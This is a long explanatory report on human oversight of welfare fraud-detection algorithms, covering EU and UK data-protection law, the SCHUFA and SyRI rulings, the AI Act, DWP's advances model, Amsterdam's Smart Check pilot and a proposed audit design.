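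Even an accurate hit rate needs a baseline. Because 18% of French households are in the target group, a model that picked households at random would be right nearly one time in five. Cnaf plans to compare its model's results with a random draw and with a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money. The second comparison is useful because an agency without a model would seldom choose at random, so a model that beats the random draw but not the simple rule may not be worth its cost. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model.

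### What a random sample measures, and what it costs

An agency that keeps checking a small random sample of claims can estimate how many claims are wrong overall, how many wrong claims its model misses, and whether error rates really differ between groups. It can also tell when the model is going out of date, because new kinds of errors turn up in the sample before anyone thinks to look for them.

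The random sample corrects only for bias in which files are selected. If officials judge one group more harshly, that will also affect the results of random checks, unless the agency has a second official review some of the files without seeing the original decision. Officials also have to search random files as thoroughly as flagged ones, or the comparison will make the model look more accurate than it is.

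Cnaf checks 6,000 random files a year, or about one household in 2,300. At an 18% error rate, around 4,900 of those households go through a check without having the kind of overpayment the model looks for, though some have smaller errors and some learn that the agency owes them money. These checks burden households, but they are few compared with the 166,000 that the model prompted in 2024, and an agency can keep paying people while it measures errors.

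A sample of 6,000 estimates the overall rate to within about one percentage point. But it includes only about 120 files from a group that makes up 2% of households, so the margin for that group is about seven points, too wide to detect most differences between groups. The agency could check extra files from the group, but its members would then face more checks to establish whether they were already checked too often. Pooling five years of samples would narrow the margin to about three points without extra checks, as long as the rules and the group's circumstances hadn't changed much.

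## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

A claimant who wants to challenge a flag in court may first have to show that a computer made a decision about her. Several laws give people stronger rights against automated decisions than against automated advice, so an agency can often avoid the duties that come with those rights by showing that an official decided. The claimant can usually still appeal against a cut in her benefit, and discrimination law still applies, but neither gives her a general right to know how the software flagged her.

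The legal distinction between fully and partly automated decisions does not match the risks well. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks of discrimination are similar in both cases.

Whether the stronger protection applies to a flag depends on how much an official has to contribute before the decision counts as human. It also depends on whether being selected for an investigation is a serious enough effect if the payment hasn't changed.

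### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability.

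The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need the third, so the legislature has to approve the automation, and claimants must be able to reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Claimants can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch regulator sees such explanations as a way for people to check whether the agency used their data lawfully and accurately.

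The leading case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the company about her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

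The Court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, which met the second condition. The third was met because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role and was itself the decision.

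The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### Testing the reasoning on a benefits flag

Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims. Officials check 980 of them and, after looking at the evidence, cut or stop 300 payments. The flag plays a determining role in who gets checked, but not in who loses money. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, Article 22 would probably not cover the 300 decisions to cut or stop payments. It could cover the 980 selections, but only if being checked is itself a significant effect.

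The Polish employment profiles would have been an easier case. They determined what help people could apply for, and counsellors almost never changed them, so it is hard to see how a court could have called them mere advice. Poland ended the scheme in 2019, four years before the ruling.

Officials may often agree with a flag without relying on it, so the details of how they work matter. The SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A claimant would need similar facts about her agency, but agencies rarely publish how often officials follow a flag or why.

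Benefits agencies also differ from the companies in SCHUFA because the same agency often runs the model and makes the decision. It can explain both, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Agencies may therefore have an argument for a narrower reading, but an official's signature alone probably won't take a decision outside Article 22. In a document published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Dutch government summarises the ruling as meaning that a decision that depends mainly on an automated score can count as automated even if a human formally makes it.

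### Is a check serious enough?

This question alarmed the Dutch government because the tax authority and the benefits service both use software to choose which returns and applications staff examine. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), an opinion by the state's law firm, Pels Rijcken, lists selection criteria such as earlier corrections, fines, a post office box address and many people registered at one address.

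The state's lawyers concluded that selecting someone for an extra check based on profiling was probably a decision that Article 22 prohibits. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) explains that Dutch law has a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, but it excludes profiling, and no sector had a specific law to fill the gap. If the lawyers were right, all risk profiling by Dutch public bodies was unlawful.

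The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) then reached a more permissive conclusion in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that choosing whom to check is a decision based on profiling, and added that people the software rates as low risk have been profiled too. But it argued that an ordinary, foreseeable check doesn't normally affect anyone significantly. It didn't consider having to send more information, waiting longer, or facing a higher chance that the agency will discover a real mistake to be enough.

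Some consequences of a flag can be significant, however:

- an unannounced home visit that follows from the computer's selection alone
- automatic sharing of the flag with other public bodies that may act on it
- repeated intrusive investigations because of one past selection
- a substantially higher chance of checks and corrections for the same people or groups, once the consequences are serious enough

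Çapkurt argues that the authority was too lenient with agencies. She accepts that anyone who applies for public money should expect officials to check facts, but says the choice to investigate shouldn't depend solely on an algorithm. If it does, she thinks that choice is probably itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The authority's position is reasonable for a request for one payslip. It is less convincing for a review like the one in Bristol, which lasted eleven months and started again within three. The last item on its list is also vague, because the authority gives no number for how large a difference, or how long a delay, would be significant. That makes it hard to apply to the British advances model, which was more than twice as likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals, though most of the resulting delays were short.

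The Dutch cabinet accepted the advice in December 2024, but in July 2025 ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the standards for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

### What counts as meaningful intervention

The Dutch authority set five conditions for using automated risk selection without a specific law. The agency must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check for it again periodically. The selection may affect the person only after meaningful human intervention, and it must not automatically have other significant effects. The agency must also tell the person about the selection no later than when it announces its decision, although it may keep the explanation general to protect fraud checks.

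An official's intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection works, understands how it influences the final decision, and can judge whether it was justified in the particular case. The officials who reviewed Dutch childcare benefits would have failed this test, because nobody told them why an application had received a high score.

Çapkurt thinks this emphasis is misplaced. She argues that the test under Article 22 is whether the official based the decision on anything besides the score, and that the article doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. An official who understands a model perfectly could still follow it every time, while one who knows nothing about it could examine the bank statements carefully.

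Çapkurt applies her test to Amsterdam's Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), an algorithm the city tried out on welfare applications in 2023. It scored 1,582 applications and marked 408 as worth investigating. Staff then worked through a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem and what income and assets the applicant had. She concludes that the score was probably not an Article 22 decision, because staff could decide against further investigation. The city abandoned the tool because it couldn't rule out bias.

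The authority's knowledge requirement is also hard to meet when an agency hides flags from officials. British caseworkers who review advances can't judge whether the model was right to flag a particular request, because they don't know which requests it flagged. An agency could teach them how the model works in general, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the authority.

The authority's later guidance seems closer to Çapkurt's view. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that human assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only what the algorithm provides. This is a better test of a benefits decision because it directs attention to the evidence in the claimant's file, but applying it still requires someone to examine how officials actually reach their decisions.

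### SyRI and the right to privacy

The best-known European judgment on welfare fraud software left the Article 22 question open. In February 2020, a district court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to look for signs of fraud. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the records and compared them with a secret risk model. It then restored the identities in suspicious cases and sent them to the social affairs ministry for further analysis. That analysis could lead to a risk report, which meant that the person was worth investigating.

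Six organisations sued the state, and two well-known writers joined them. The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it, but found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The law didn't specify which facts could justify calling someone a higher risk, the model was secret, and nobody told people that the system had processed their data.

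The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no legal effect of its own, but left open whether Article 22 applied. The judgment therefore supports the view that suspicion can seriously affect a person before any payment changes. It doesn't establish that every flag is an automated decision, or that risk scoring is unlawful. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress, the ruling is limited to the circumstances of SyRI.

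A privacy claim may also help an individual claimant more than an Article 22 claim would. According to Çapkurt, Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an agency obtained in breach of fundamental rights such as privacy, but they don't necessarily exclude it for a breach of the GDPR alone. If the evidence came from an unlawful profile, excluding it could let the claimant keep their benefit.

### The EU AI Act

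The EU's AI Act regulates some systems because of their purpose, even if they only advise. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that helps officials decide whether to demand money back could fall under this entry. The wording leaves room for an agency to argue that its model isn't covered because it only chooses files to check.

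The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. However, a listed system can never use the exemption if it profiles people. A model that predicts which claimants have been overpaid does profile people, so it is not exempt, even though its flags may seem to be only preparatory. The exemption could still cover a tool that only sorts scanned documents by type, since it probably does not profile anyone.

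The Act applies only to AI, however, and its definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The profile that DUO used to select Dutch students was a simple set of rules, so it would probably fall outside the Act even though it contributed to disparities. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Officials must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. Agencies must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, awareness of automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop biased advice from shifting people's choices.

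None of these high-risk duties applies to benefits agencies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before then.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority treats people badly because of behaviour or characteristics from an unrelated context. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from details with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality. The guidelines aren't binding, and an agency can argue that a detail is relevant because it predicts fraud. Still, as of December 2026, this ban and the GDPR restrict European benefits models more than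 the human oversight article does.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and SCHUFA does not bind its courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

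Under the Act, agencies may now generally make significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which are common in disability claims. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant, so a future government could narrow or widen the protection without a new Act.

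HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout took place before these rules, but it shows how the test might apply. HMRC maintained that staff made each suspension decision, but the staff had almost no evidence that could have led them to a different conclusion, so it would be odd to call their involvement meaningful. Stopping a family's payments for weeks also looks like a significant effect, though it would be harder to argue that a one-day delay to an advance is significant.

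The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the limit for Universal Credit. As a safeguard, the Act requires a person to make the decision about the claimant's benefit. This can prevent a wrong cut, but the person decides after the bank's search has determined whose claim is questioned.

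### Due process in the United States

In American constitutional law, courts start with what the claimant stands to lose, whether a person or software made the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that people on welfare have a right to a hearing before the government ends their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government.

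A claimant therefore doesn't need to prove that an official deferred to the computer. But due process protects her against losing her benefit, so a flag that leads only to questions will rarely trigger that protection. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, adds that individual hearings are a poor remedy for mistakes that affect thousands of people, particularly if nobody at the hearing can explain how the software works. Successful claimants may also wait years for compensation. A hearing can still protect someone who has good evidence and knows how to use it.

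### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two problems. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a bad model by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

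Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. On this view, a promise that "a person decides" should prompt an inquiry into the system.

Defenders of oversight rules accept much of his criticism but disagree that the rules are mainly a distraction. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that people do more than correct a computer's mistakes. An official can listen to a claimant, give reasons, slow down a harmful process or take responsibility for the result. The paper argues that laws should specify which of these jobs the person is there to do and provide the conditions for doing it. In another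 2023 article, Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert defend human intervention as a way to stop organisations from handing responsibility to their systems.

Staff were involved in many false fraud findings in Michigan, which supports Green's doubt that oversight is a guarantee, but the Colorado child protection trial suggests that a well-prepared team can use a score to make better decisions. Green's argument is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. It is weaker against a rule that requires the agency to prove that the person makes a difference, because he proposes something similar.

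In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority to produce a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its selection tools against the legal requirements. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), one of the regulator's concerns was that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority could not show it was.

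## Ways to reduce reliance on the flag, and how well they work

An agency that has to prove its officials make a difference can change what they see or the conditions they work in. Each remedy addresses only some of the five routes by which a flag can affect a claimant.

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score | Deference, blame | Trials with child protection staff and other professionals, with mixed results |
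| Mix flagged claims with random ones | Deference, feedback | DWP does this but has published no test of its effect on officials |
| Ask for a judgment before showing the score | Deference | Experiments with other users |
| Give reasons for the flag | Deference, blame | One experiment with police officers |
| Plant test cases with known answers | Deference | Researchers have used them to measure caseworkers' mistakes, not to reduce them |
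| Audit agreements as well as overrides | Blame | No known trial |
| Protect time per case | Workload | Observational evidence from Polish employment offices |
| Keep paying until there is a finding | Default consequences | HMRC and DWP have changed their practice, without a controlled comparison |

None of these remedies changes which claims the software flags.

### Hiding the score

If officials never see the score, they can't defer to it and nobody can blame them for ignoring it, but they also lose any useful information it contains. The control group in the Colorado child protection trial worked without a score, so the trial in effect tested hiding it. In that trial, hiding the score looked like the worse option for the children.

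The evidence suggests that seeing bad advice makes people's decisions worse. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers favoured men only after seeing the biased model's advice. Los Angeles caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did worse than colleagues who saw none.

An accurate score is worth showing to officials if they are free to disagree with it. If they would get into trouble for ignoring it, the agency may do better to hide it from them.

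Hiding the score achieves little if officials know every file in the queue was flagged. At the agency described earlier, 30% of the 200 flagged claims were wrong, compared with 5% of the other 800. Officials who know the queue holds only flagged claims can assume a 30% risk for each. If the agency adds 20 random unflagged claims to the queue, the average risk falls only to 28%. If it adds 200, the risk falls to 17.5%, but officials then have to check about 190 more people whose claims are correct.

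### What Foxglove found about DWP's algorithm

One British case suggests that a flag does not always sway the official. In 2021 Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal challenges over technology, joined a disabled people's organisation in investigating a DWP algorithm that they feared unfairly targeted disabled claimants.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes what Foxglove learned over three years. According to the DWP, caseworkers did not see the risk score and received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". An update dated 2 May 2025 on the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People's fundraising page, *Help us fight the DWP’s secret benefits algorithm* (2021), gives the same findings.

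Neither group named the system in its findings, but it was very probably the Universal Credit advances model. The coalition said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used the algorithm on Universal Credit claimants, and the safeguards match those DWP has published for the advances model. In July 2025, DWP also said this was the only machine-learning model it was using at scale. However, Local Government Lawyer's *DWP faces legal action over use of algorithm* reported that the groups' original legal letter was about the General Matching Service. Unless the two are the same system, the findings don't clear the system the groups first set out to challenge.

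If DWP's description is accurate, its design should prevent caseworkers from deferring to the score. Selection can still be unequal, because the score determines which requests get a review. The coalition wrote that people with higher scores were more likely to face an investigation.

Hiding the score therefore doesn't show that the algorithm treats disabled people fairly. DWP's later fairness figures are better evidence. In those figures, the advances model referred people who reported an illness much less often than other people, although reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled. But the same model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

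DWP has not published what share of the caseworkers' queue is low risk, so it is hard to say how well mixing in those cases disguises the flags. Foxglove also had to rely on the department's description of the process. To measure the effect of hiding the score, DWP would have to show it to some caseworkers and compare their decisions with everyone else's.

### Judging first, and seeing the reasons

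An agency can ask officials to record their own view before they see the score. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgment. The participants weren't benefits officials, who might be less easily misled in their own field.

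The field evidence for forming a view first is less encouraging. Teams in Douglas County did this and then mostly ignored the score, while teams in the Colorado trial saw the score before their discussion and made better decisions. The two counties differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a fair test of when to show the score. But committing to a view first may lead officials to disregard good advice as well as bad. It also works poorly in a queue of flagged claims, because officials already know a claim was flagged when they open the file.

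Giving officials the reason for a flag should help most when they can check it, as with a mismatch in reported wages. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no clear effect on officers' trust, but the experiment didn't test whether they helped officers find errors. A specific reason could also lead an official to focus on that issue and miss mistakes elsewhere in the file.

### Test cases and audits

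Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could do something similar with closed cases whose correct outcome it knows, attaching false flags to some of them. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers shows that this method can measure how far people are misled by wrong advice, but not that regular testing would make them more careful. The agency would also need to keep false flags away from live claims, where a mistake could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

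Audits should cover decisions that agree with the flag as well as those that don't. The Polish system demanded a justification only for overrides. An agency could instead ask for a short reason for every decision and have a second official check a random sample of both kinds. Disagreeing would then involve no extra paperwork, but officials would still have reason to fear clearing a fraudster. Writing and checking the reasons would also take time, so officials in a short-staffed office might end up writing the same stock phrase in every file.

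### Time and money

Agencies can give officials enough time for each check by limiting the number of flags to what staff can handle. Suppose ten officials each have 30 hours a week for checks. If the software flags 400 claims a week, they have 45 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 90 minutes, the agency should raise the cut-off until the software flags only 200. It will miss more wrong claims, but officials will have time to examine the evidence in the ones they open. The Polish interviews suggest why this matters, though nobody there compared similar offices where officials had more or less time.

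Continuing payments during an investigation protects claimants even if officials' judgment doesn't improve. HMRC's 2026 Child Benefit process does this in part by giving families a month to reply before it suspends payments. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 families who each receive £45 a week, 600 of them wrongly, and takes eight weeks to check them. If it keeps paying, it gives £144,000 to ineligible families and may struggle to recover it. If it suspends everyone, it withholds £216,000 from families who are entitled to it. Early suspension may still be justified when a claim is very likely to be fraudulent, but it is much harder to defend when the flag comes from a weak data match.

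### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to improve how it selects welfare applications for investigation. Its staff screen every welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city had "wrongly harassed people" in those cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

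In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each detail contributed to the score. It used 15 details, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it marked applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

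Three people handled each flagged application in turn, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register. One checked whether it needed an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The city also planned work instructions and training to counter automation bias. The published results concern which applicants the model flagged, so they don't show whether these precautions worked.

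#### Testing and correcting the bias

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
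| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

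Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with errors, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases without errors, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

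The correction also widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and it increased the model's bias against full-time parents. When groups have different error rates, a developer generally can't make them equal on every measure of fairness at once.

#### Consultation

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives, objected. The developers then removed age and some other details from the model. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

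Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported it because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, said they had "distrusted it from the start". The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

#### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged 408 of them, or about a quarter, according to Çapkurt's legal analysis. Under the old process, caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model's cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but far fewer of the real applications did. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

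The bias was harder to fix because it had changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Some of the gap between women and men could be due to chance. If 200 of the marked applications did not need investigating and half of all applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 came from women and 90 from men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference by nationality as substantial, so chance may not explain it.

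Accounts differ on whether the model outperformed the officials. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, says the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives. The two accounts can hardly both be right, because more investigations with the same chance of finding a problem would produce more false positives.

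The sources also disagree about the comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with how staff had handled earlier applicants. A control group screened by staff during the same period would have allowed a direct comparison.

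#### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. De Koning agreed that the city could not "definitely" say the model was fair, but he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had urged it to stop. He argued that correcting for nationality could leave a model unfair to groups such as migrant women, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. He suggested looking instead for people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

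Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. His objection is fair, and the city has repeatedly postponed the report it promised on that bias. But the pilot gave little reason to think the model would have treated applicants better.

### Advice from the Center for Democracy & Technology

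Amsterdam consulted widely, but the people most affected could not stop the project. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Loop* that benefit recipients should have formal powers over such systems, at least to obtain information about them, if not to veto them. They wrote the guidance for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, drawing on a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and recipients.

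One proposal is for agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is suitable at all, and to keep asking after it goes live. Recipients can notice mistakes that staff miss, such as a record that belongs to somebody else. The proposal includes paying them for this work and making sure the payment doesn't reduce their benefits.

For individual decisions, they recommend that agencies:

- state who is responsible and how far staff may depart from the system's output
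- give staff enough time and information to change a decision
- record when and how staff intervene, and check whether some groups benefit more than others
- make sure that staff incentives favour the right outcome

This advice is sensible, and it covers workload and blame better than most rules on human oversight. But it comes with the caveat that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight suit benefits, or what training officials need. The third recommendation also needs to cover cases in which staff didn't intervene, because an agency that records only interventions won't learn when staff should have intervened but didn't.

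### An audit plan for one agency

Ugale argues that pilots and audits should examine how people use a score as well as how accurate it is. Here is how an agency whose officials normally see the flag could do that.

Over six months, the agency randomly samples 2,000 flagged claims and 1,000 unflagged ones and puts them in a single queue. For a randomly chosen half of each kind, officials can see whether the software flagged the claim and why. For the other half, they see only the file. Every official handles claims from both halves, so differences between officials largely cancel out. The unflagged claims make it harder for officials to guess which claims were flagged, and they give a rough idea of what the software misses.

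For each claim, the agency logs:

- the score, the reason for any flag, and whether the official could see them
- the time spent, the documents requested and what the claimant sent
- the decision and the reason for it, whether or not it agrees with the flag
- whether the decision rests on evidence or on a missed deadline
- any days without payment, and the result of any appeal

A second, experienced official then judges each claim without knowing the first decision or whether the software had flagged it. This official must be able to request more documents, because the first official may have stopped looking too early. Payments continue until both officials have finished. At an hour per file, the second check takes 3,000 hours, about two people's work for a year.

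The second official will sometimes be wrong too, so the agency also gives each official a few closed cases with known answers. Some are wrongly flagged, and others contain an error but no flag.

Suppose the second check finds that 300 of the 1,000 flagged claims in each half were wrong and 700 were correct. The table shows what officials might do when they can't see the flag, and two possible results when they can.

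| | Wrong claims sanctioned | Correct claims sanctioned | Agreement with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag hidden | 210 (70%) | 35 (5%) | 24.5% |
| Flag shown, result A | 240 (80%) | 35 (5%) | 27.5% |
| Flag shown, result B | 270 (90%) | 210 (30%) | 48% |

In result A, officials use the flag to find 30 more wrong claims without sanctioning more people whose claims are correct. In result B, they find 60 more wrong claims but also sanction 175 more people whose claims are correct. Officials agree with the flag less than half the time in both cases, so a manager who looked only at the agreement rate might think officials in result B were resisting the software.

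The agency should set its standard before it sees the results. For example, it could conclude that officials add independent judgment if, with the flag visible, they sanction wrong claims at a rate at least 50 percentage points higher than correct ones, and if seeing the flag raises the share of correct claims they sanction by no more than 3 points. With 700 correct claims in each half and a 5% error rate, the margin of error on that increase is about 2.3 points, so the sample is just large enough. Result A meets both conditions. Result B meets the first, with a gap of 60 points, but far exceeds the 3-point limit in the second.

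Both conditions are necessary. If officials sanctioned 40% of wrong claims and 40% of correct ones whether or not they saw the flag, they would be deciding independently of the software but still not judging the evidence. They would need more time or better documents, and hiding the flag wouldn't help. After result B, the agency should hide the flag in everyday work, or remove the penalties for disagreeing with it and run the audit again.
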